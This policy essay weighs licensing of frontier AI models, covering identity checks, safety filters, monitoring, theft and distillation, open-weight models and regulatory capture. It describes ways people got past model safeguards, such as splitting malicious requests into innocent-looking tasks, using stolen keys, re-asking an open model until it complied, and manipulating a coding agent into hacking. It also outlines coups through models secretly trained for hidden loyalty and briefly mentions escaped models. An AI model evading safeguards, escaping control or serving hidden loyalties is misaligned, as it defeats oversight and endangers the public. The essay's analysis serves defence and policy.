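
The calculation overstates how well the safeguards work together, because it assumes that they work independently. An attacker with a stolen account gets past the identity check and also hides behind the owner's name, so one theft defeats two safeguards.

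### Checking who the user is

Know-your-customer rules require a business to verify who its customers are before serving them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest them for models that have some safe uses but could also threaten public safety, along with limits on how far customers can retrain the model. Requiring identity checks for every chatbot would be excessive, because even a pupil who wants help with fractions would have to prove who they are.

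*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access, which regulators would administer. In the lowest tier, anyone could use a deliberately limited model for learning, even anonymously. Models for research and business would require registration, identity checks and records of use, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through a service that logs their activity and can cut off their access. A model would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record. A developer therefore couldn't move a frontier model into the lowest tier by calling it a teaching aid.

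Toh and Jain's top tier seems too strict, because it would take the best models away from the many people who use them for recipes and homework. A licence could instead restrict particular abilities, so that everyone could use the model but only verified customers could get its full help with hacking or virology. Anthropic already does something like this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a verification programme that lets people who defend computer systems keep using the company's models for work that safeguards might otherwise block.

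A user's identity matters because a request often doesn't reveal what the user intends. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models for biological research that could also support weapons development. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude draft an entire grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The drafting took about an hour, and the filters did not block it. The same research could help someone weaken such a virus or preserve its strength. Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm, but it concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

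Determined attackers can get around identity checks. In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking activist spent a month using Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist used the model only through stolen API keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use it, and mixed these requests with the rightful owners' traffic. Other criminals buy access from resellers, who replace each stolen key as it runs out. One group sent victims through a genuine identity check on a copycat website and then took over the verified session.

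A licence could require developers to set spending limits on new API keys, watch for sudden changes in how customers use them, and make legitimate resellers check their own customers. These measures would raise the price of stolen access, though a well-funded gang could still buy it. They would probably be more effective against an angry loner with no criminal contacts.

### Refusing to help

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Many also run a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A licence could require both, and the agency could hire people to try to get past these safeguards before it approves a release.

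Anthropic's cases show that how well safeguards work depends heavily on how a user asks. When an operator in Iran used Claude to build spyware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. A group in northern Yemen also split up its work and hid its purpose while using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

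Filters do better when they cover a narrow field. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model could have. The filters did not stop the project but seem to have made Claude much less useful to it, though this relies on Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

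Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that 89.6 per cent of participants, who had little training in biology, reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to both good and harmful uses, despite the safeguards. Developers allow much of this information on purpose, so the figure is not the safeguards' failure rate. In two of Anthropic's five biology cases, which involved venoms and toxins, the filter let most of the work through by design. The filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the same toxins can lead to painkillers.

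The agency would have to decide what a filter should block and how reliably it should do so. If it required developers to block everything that could help a weapons programme, vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool. Strict filters for the public and looser ones for verified laboratories would reduce this problem, but only if the identity checks worked.

### How much models help

Refusing a request protects people only if the model could have helped with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough laboratory test of whether models can help novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and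 the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). At growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI users' confidence in the models fell over the weeks.

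This trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double it.

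The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. But the models ran without their safety filters, so the results cannot be credited to those safeguards.

The biggest reason not to rely on the result now is the models the participants used. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right pieces of DNA, but only 12 of them succeeded, so poor manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

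But the notebooks show that many participants had ordered the right pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the practical work was about 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent found by counting all 56 participants. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute several important mistakes to the models and report that 2026 models no longer make them. The 41 per cent may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully. Even so, better advice would have given many more participants a chance of success.

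Hong and colleagues, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report among others, note that researchers have rarely checked whether a model's high test scores lead to better work in a laboratory. Zhang tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better on their own than with a novice directing them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

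The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) suggests that people with basic university-level biology may benefit more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also cites work showing that frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and warn against relying on attackers' inexperience to protect the public.

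Some of the newest tests are too small to be conclusive. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices tried to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but 20 people are far too few to support that, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either one helps beyond a search engine.

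OpenAI's latest tests focus more on what a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the document OpenAI published with its newest models. In one test, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it carries out laboratory work in a simulation and modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms. If models can do such work reliably, a novice's inexperience will matter less wherever a machine can do the physical work.

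The evidence that AI helps novices is therefore strong for computer work but much weaker for laboratory work, where the best trial used models that are now more than a year out of date. A licensing agency could fund a larger trial using current models with their filters switched off. Until someone runs one, it would be reckless to treat the 2025 result as proof that biology filters are unnecessary.

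### Monitoring, bans and reports

People have already misused AI for computer crime. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a group that it believes, with high confidence, worked for the Chinese state. According to Fortune (2025), the group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations around the world. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the targets included government agencies, banks, technology firms and chemical manufacturers, and that the group got into a small number of them.

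Claude did much of the work that skilled hackers used to do. Guru and colleagues explain that people set the overall direction, while Claude searched networks for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and decided what to try next. A person directed the final theft of data. Monitoring caught the group, which was using a service that Anthropic ran, but only after it had broken into some of its targets. The public learned about the campaign only on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic first noticed it.

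The group was hard to recognise from its individual actions. Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers with medium scores. Unlike them, it had linked the techniques together so that the agent could move from one to the next without help. A licence condition that only required developers to look for forbidden techniques would miss this. Developers would also have to examine what an account does over days or weeks.

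Monitoring also has to be fast. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A team that reviewed suspicious accounts the next morning would have been too late. Anthropic now blocks some activities, including ransomware development and mass data theft, in real time on its most capable models. A licence could set a maximum response time for the most serious kinds of misuse and require staged attacks to test it.

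The problem appears to be growing, according to Anthropic's records. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts they had enough detail about, so the figures don't describe all misuse of Claude, let alone of other models.

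None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 publication involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. This might mean that the safeguards work, but Mythos was available to few customers, and an attacker who went undetected would not appear in the company's records.

A ban may achieve little if the user can come back. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Investigators traced the request to a platform that secretly gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

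The platform's developers also changed it so that requests Claude would probably refuse went to another company's more permissive model. Incident reports could make this kind of switching harder. If Anthropic had to report such a platform within, say, 72 hours, the licensing agency could warn every other licensed developer while the operator was still looking for a replacement for Claude. The agency would need to share technical details, such as payment patterns and network addresses, because an operator with many false names could get past a warning that gave only a name. The warning would not stop the operator from switching to an unlicensed model.

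### Thieves and foreign states

Foreign states sometimes use models as ordinary customers under false names, in which case they face the same checks, filters and monitoring as other customers. If a state steals the model's parameters, it can run the model on its own computers without any of those safeguards. The other licence conditions therefore depend on the developer keeping the parameters secure.

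Smith suggests that a licence require controls on who can use the parameters, programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and protection built into the hardware. A licence could also require the developer to hire experts to try to steal the model. A developer probably can't secure a model completely against a major intelligence service, but each barrier gives the developer more time to notice an attempted theft.

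Vetting users carefully does little good if the developer then lets them download the model. In February 2023 Meta allowed researchers to apply for copies of its language model, LLaMA. According to Anderljung and colleagues, people had posted the model's parameters on several websites within a week, in breach of Meta's terms. If Meta had given the same researchers access through its own servers, a dishonest one could still have misused the model but could not have published it. Tiered access to a dangerous model should therefore let users run it only on the developer's servers.

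Intruders can also reach a developer's models through its suppliers, as the people who accessed Anthropic's Mythos through a vendor's system had already shown. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its keys to several companies' models. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. A licence that applied only to the developer's own buildings would not have covered the companies the criminal attacked.

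A rival can copy a model without stealing its parameters, because distillation requires only the model's answers. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 151 million exchanges with Claude for distillation between May and July 2026. A model copied this way doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Identity checks and limits on unusually heavy use would make such copying slower and more expensive.

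Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe this copying as misuse, because the copies compete with its products. A licensing agency should require developers to prevent copying when the copied abilities are dangerous, but should leave ordinary disputes between competitors to the courts.

### The developer's own staff and leaders

An engineer at an AI developer might sell a copy of the model, switch off the filters for a friend, or use an unreleased model to break into a bank. Identity checks would not prevent any of this. Licence conditions should ensure that no one can copy the parameters or remove a safeguard alone, and that staff cannot alter the records of what they did. Access to a version without safeguards should require a reason and have a time limit.

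American law already takes this approach to dangerous germs and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues describe, most people who possess them must register with the government, undergo a security assessment and accept inspections. A similar scheme for AI could cover the few employees with access to a frontier model's parameters. It would affect far fewer people than a licence for every AI engineer.

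The company's leaders are harder to restrain because they appoint the people who check everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country. In the past, anyone who attempted a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, they might obey whoever controlled them.

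They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI openly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to serve that person, and the loyalty might stay hidden until the armed forces were using them. Or a small group could keep the most powerful models to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and hack its opponents.

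Nobody has used AI to stage a coup, and the argument that someone could assumes AI that is much more capable than people and that armies trust with real power. But a licence could guard against such a coup without adding much burden. It could forbid anyone, including the chief executive, from using a frontier model without safeguards and records. Independent experts could examine how the company trained its models and look for hidden loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden one. The company might also have to give several outside bodies access to its best models, so that no small group had abilities that nobody else knew about.

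These conditions would have to apply before a model's release, since a chief executive who planned to seize power would have no reason to sell it. They would also depend on employees willing to speak up. An agency that received an anonymous warning could compare it with records the executive could not change. The agency would be much less help if the government itself were behind the plot.

### What a licence would add

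Developers already do many of these things without a licence. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it described as a precaution. It also bans accounts, runs its verification programme and publishes reports on misuse, and it reports that other companies have taken similar steps with their models' most advanced biological abilities.

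A licence would matter most for developers that do less to prevent misuse. The platform that sent refused requests to a more permissive model shows how one company's caution can drive a user to a competitor. A shared minimum standard would close that route among licensed developers. It would also stop a company from quietly weakening its safeguards when customers complained or a rival took its business. The state laws, by contrast, enforce only what each developer has chosen to promise.

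The agency could also demand better information. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and describes them as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so outsiders can't tell from them how often its filters fail. A licence could require every developer to report how many serious misuse attempts it detected, how long it took to stop them and how many banned users returned. The agency could then see which safeguards worked and require developers with weaker ones to improve them.

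None of the studies and cases described here isolates the effect of a legal requirement. The trials compared people who had different tools, and the companies' reports describe measures they took for many reasons. Researchers could compare developers' behaviour before and after the laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. But developers that started looking harder for misuse would find more of it even if the true amount was falling. How often hired testers got through the safeguards before and after the law would be a better measure than the amount of misuse found.

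### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A licence that required identity checks and monitoring could link these conversations to a verified name, and some people would stop asking legitimate questions. The danger could be greater for dissidents. One of the Iranian operators that Anthropic banned was building spyware disguised as tools for getting around censorship, and a dissident who wanted a model's help to recognise it might be too afraid to submit a passport. Thieves would also have a reason to steal the identity documents.

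Monitoring would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 400 of Larkfield's 40 million users plan serious harm, and that its system detects 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in 1,000. It would flag 380 dangerous people and about 40,000 harmless ones. Larkfield's staff would then read the conversations of all these people, fewer than one in 100 of whom would be planning serious harm. Similarly, when Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science.

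Defenders of monitoring can reply that most people would hardly notice it. Under a tiered system, someone who only wanted help with a tax form could remain anonymous. Automatic filters could block the worst requests without showing them to anyone, and a separate company could confirm a customer's identity without passing on the documents. The law could require police to get a warrant before seeing a conversation.

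This answer works better for the public than for the people who need the restricted abilities. A biologist might have to let a developer keep records of unpublished research, and a security firm might have to reveal weaknesses in its clients' systems. Some customers currently avoid this by paying for a service that keeps no records, but the platform for life scientists used such a service to hide what its users were doing. Anthropic argues that developers need to keep at least some data to provide safe access to advanced biological abilities. Developers now largely decide for themselves how long they keep records, who can read them and whether to use them for anything else. A licence could allow them to keep records but set limits on each of these.

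## What licensing cannot reach, and whom it favours

Identity checks, filters and monitoring protect the public only where a developer has to apply them. A user whom Anthropic bans can download an open-weight model the same day, and no licensing agency will know how they use it. People may also use models too small to need a licence, or models from countries that don't require one. Rival developers can copy much of a licensed model's ability by training on its answers. These routes often overlap. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a foreign open-weight model, and American security agencies say that Moonshot trained it partly on the output of an American model.

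How much harm licensing fails to prevent depends on how good these alternatives are. A criminal loses a lot by having to use a model from three years ago, but may hardly notice the difference if the model is from last spring.

### Models anyone can download

The best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in early December 2026, by one measure of general ability. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) took each open model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

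Three months is probably the low end. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI reports a May 2026 finding that the average lag was four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are a better guide to how a model handles new problems.

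The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models matters more for misuse. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in the summer of 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The network had no defenders, so most real companies would be harder targets.

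In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap was six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. That is larger than most of AISI's figures, but Epoch uses different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap is growing.

Attackers can do a lot even with a model that is seven months behind. The group that used Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies in September 2025 was using a model that is now more than a year old. A group that wanted to repeat the campaign could probably download a model at least as capable, and nobody would be monitoring how they used it. In a related test, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users, and it turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

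The safeguards built into open models are weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

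An American licensing agency could stop American companies from publishing dangerous models, but in December 2026 that would achieve little by itself. If the agency had refused to let Amazon publish Ergo, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. A refusal would matter much more if an American company wanted to publish a model ahead of every foreign one. So far the government has mostly left open models alone, and the White House's August framework reportedly covers only closed ones. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it.

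### Small models and falling costs

A fixed compute threshold covers less and less as training methods improve, and the cost of running a model is falling even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

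Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at fivefold to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye also find the fall slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to less than fivefold two years later.

These are the prices that users pay, so they don't show how many developers will fall below a training threshold, but they give some idea of what an attack would cost. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with a Claude model from late 2025. If the price of that performance fell 13-fold a year, the same attack would cost about $6.50 after one year and 50 cents after two. Even if the price fell only fivefold a year, the attack would cost $3.40 after two years, cheap enough for a gang to try it on every company in a business directory.

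Models also become small enough to run at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. If that still holds, an ability that a developer keeps behind identity checks today could run on a gaming computer within about a year, and its owner would not need an account with anyone to use it.

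### Foreign developers and copied models

American courts can do little to a foreign developer that has no money, staff or customers within their reach. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai could ignore an American licensing law, and Americans could still easily download their models. China also regulates generative AI, but the American government has no say in its rules.

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier even though they seem to have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though one data centre is only a rough guide to a whole country.

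American officials attribute much of the Chinese companies' success to distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning about it. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

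According to the agencies, the companies reach American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which help them get around regional restrictions and make their requests hard to trace. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When an American company blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. They also check the answers they get for signs of tampering. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

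The agencies see distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data. If regulators accepted such a figure, a very capable copy could fall outside a law that, like the final version of SB 1047, covered only models costing more than $100 million to train.

At least one detail in the warning can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August and September 2025. The general claim has better support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated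 ways. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

A licence could require American developers to guard their models' answers more carefully. If the official is right, this could widen the gap. But if Chinese companies could have made most of their progress on their own, stricter checks would annoy customers without holding anyone back for long.

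The agencies recommend that American developers look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at full capacity, and share their findings with each other. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. That seems risky, because a vaccine company that sent an unusual number of requests could get worse answers and never find out why.

Limiting who can use a model is a surer way to prevent distillation, since people can't copy answers from a model they can't use. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant data extracted from Claude Fable 5, which was publicly available. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed models when Moonshot published it. If a licence had restricted Fable 5 to vetted customers for its first six months, Moonshot might have had to wait about six months longer, but so would other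 people with good uses for the model.

### When attackers switch

How much misuse licensing prevents depends on the alternatives to licensed services, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people make 100 attempts at serious misuse, 80 with licensed services and 20 with unlicensed models. Licensing blocks 90 per cent of the 80, which is 72 attempts, and the other 8 get through. If people give up on half of the blocked attempts and repeat the other half with unlicensed models, the number of attempts with unlicensed models rises from 20 to 56.

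If an attempt at misuse with a licensed model counts as one unit of expected harm, an attempt with an alternative that is 30 per cent as useful counts as 0.3.

| | Alternatives 30% as useful | Alternatives 90% as useful |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without licensing | 80 + (20 × 0.3) = 86 | 80 + (20 × 0.9) = 98 |
| Harm with licensing | 8 + (56 × 0.3) = 24.8 | 8 + (56 × 0.9) = 58.4 |
| Reduction | 61.2 ÷ 86 ≈ 71% | 39.6 ÷ 98 ≈ 40% |

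With the better alternatives, nearly all of the remaining benefit comes from people who give up after a refusal instead of switching. An angry teenager may well give up, but a ransomware gang probably won't. If everyone switched, licensing would reduce expected harm by about 59 per cent with the weaker alternatives but only 7 per cent with the better ones.

Nobody can convert a lag in months directly into one of these percentages. A model six months behind may be useless for an attack that only the newest models can carry out, but adequate for one that models could manage a year ago. For any kind of attack, the percentage rises as open models improve, so the licence mainly delays misuse. It could do this for each new ability, because new abilities appear first in the best closed models.

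That time is useful only if somebody uses it. AISI describes the gap as a chance for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. In six months they could find and repair many flaws in widely used software, as long as they deliver each fix before an attacker can learn from it. But six months is far too short to prepare a country for an engineered epidemic.

Some protection doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), an essay against licensing, recommends securing sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA. A machine that blocks dangerous sequences would stop an attacker whether the instructions came from Claude, Kimi or a library book.

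### Closing the gaps

Governments could try to bring more developers under the licence by controlling their access to chips and customers. Cloud companies could verify the identity of anyone who rents enough chips to train a frontier model, and report the largest jobs to the licensing agency. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that auditors could receive anonymous records of how the biggest data centres use their chips, without learning what customers were computing. A foreign developer that relied on American data centres would then have to apply for a licence or train its model elsewhere.

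These checks would catch hardly anyone who uses an existing model, because running one takes far less computing than training it. AISI estimated that a simulated attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19, though it was less successful than one with the best models. No cloud company could investigate every customer who spends that much.

Belfield would also make access to chips depend on good regulation. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate the most advanced chips, and countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import them. This is more feasible than it sounds, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, fewer than supply the goods that countries control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

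American export controls already restrict China's supply of chips, and Horinger's small capacity suggests that they may have had some effect. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers have brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Distillation also lets a developer with fewer chips benefit from computing that its rivals have paid for. The controls may have kept Chinese developers from taking the lead, but those developers are not far behind.

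Howard argued in 2023 that volunteers around the world could link their gaming computers and train a model together, so a limit on training could work only with surveillance of everyone's personal computer. Belfield accepts that his own plan would be much less compelling if such training became practical. Volunteers are unlikely to train a frontier model this way soon, given that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. They might manage to train one a few years behind the frontier.

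A country could also keep unlicensed models out of its market. The EU AI Act already gives foreign developers a reason to comply, because it applies to companies that offer their models in Europe. If American businesses could buy only licensed models, a Chinese developer that wanted them as customers would need a licence. But a company that gives its model away may have few American sales to lose, and criminals would still find copies online.

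A ban would deprive honest businesses of cheaper products. AISI paid $6.12 a task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for a comparable Claude model on tasks that both could reliably solve. A ban would do less damage if it covered only models that tests had shown to have dangerous abilities, because a small shop could then keep using a harmless Chinese chatbot.

The United States would need an agreement with China to reach the developers of the best open-weight models. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would develop safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Members would get access to advanced chips in return. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did, whereas open models catch up in months.

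The two countries could agree on something narrower much sooner, such as testing whether each leading model can help with biological weapons before anyone publishes its parameters. Only a few companies publish models close to the frontier, and an engineered virus would threaten both countries. But China would probably resist a rule that fell mainly on its own companies, which gain users worldwide by publishing their models. The United States might have to offer something in return, such as more chips, which would make Chinese models better.

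### Whether licences protect large companies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out many of these gaps soon after Altman first appeared before the Senate. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), they argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law, and that training would become so cheap that governments could not police everyone who could afford it. Licensing only the most powerful models would, they wrote, "at most, buy a few years of time". They cited Falcon, one of the best open language models of the day, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million to train.

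They were right that abilities would spread quickly, and their estimate of a few years now looks too long. But while matching an old model has become cheaper, building the best one has become vastly more expensive, and far fewer companies can afford to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that licensing would leave a few companies in control of the best models. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one flaw could make them all vulnerable. If one employer's software rejected a job applicant, every other employer might be using the same software. The companies would have great influence over what people could discuss and what they came to believe. They could also dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand AI.

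Howard's version is more alarming. He reasons that because no developer can guarantee harmless use, a licensing regime has to keep the full model from the public and offer only a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model, and their advantage over everyone else would grow as AI improved. Others would then try to steal the model or take over the organisation that controlled it. Howard thinks the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, even if it never favoured anyone for political reasons, because it would decide who could build the technology.

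The danger from insiders is real, but companies already keep their best models to themselves voluntarily. Howard would rather see powerful models published, so that the many people who want to protect society can use them against the few who want to harm it. That may work for software, where a defender can fix a flaw once for everybody. But in biology, one successful attacker could start an epidemic, and defenders would need months to respond even if they had the same model.

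It is also hard to argue both that nobody can enforce a licence and that it would shut out competitors, because a rule that everyone can ignore doesn't protect anyone's market. Both can be true only if the law stops honest start-ups but misses criminals and foreign companies, which could easily happen with a low threshold. For example, a 30-person company in Ohio might spend half a year on its application while China's Moonshot released a better model for free.

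A high threshold would avoid most of this. If only companies that spent $1 billion a year on research needed a licence, struggling start-ups would not have to apply. Belfield expects compliance to cost the companies that did apply only a small fraction of what they spend on development. A company that could match Anthropic's spending on computing could easily afford a $20 million application, although a long wait for a decision might hurt it more than the fee.

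The law could also offer a fast track for models that cross the threshold but are clearly harmless. A company that trains a very large model to forecast the weather could file a short description and release the model after 14 days unless the agency objected. Some developers would be tempted to pass off a risky model as a harmless one, so the agency would need to test a random sample of fast-tracked models and punish false descriptions severely. Developers just below the threshold could register without needing approval.

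A high threshold can leave dangerous models unlicensed, though, because a small company can build one. Requiring more developers to hold a licence leaves attackers fewer unlicensed models to switch to, but it also means more newcomers have to deal with the paperwork.

### Evidence from other licensed industries

American airlines once needed two kinds of licence, one based on public need and the other on safety. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and a newcomer had to show that the public needed its service. Established airlines could oppose the application, and the board admitted no new major airline in those 40 years. Congress then phased out the public-need test for domestic flights but kept the safety certificate, and dozens of new airlines started within a few years.

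The first period supports Howard's fear that a board would protect established companies. The second suggests that a safety licence need not keep new companies out of a market. An AI agency should therefore judge only whether a developer is safe, not whether the country needs another developer, and rivals should have no right to oppose an application.

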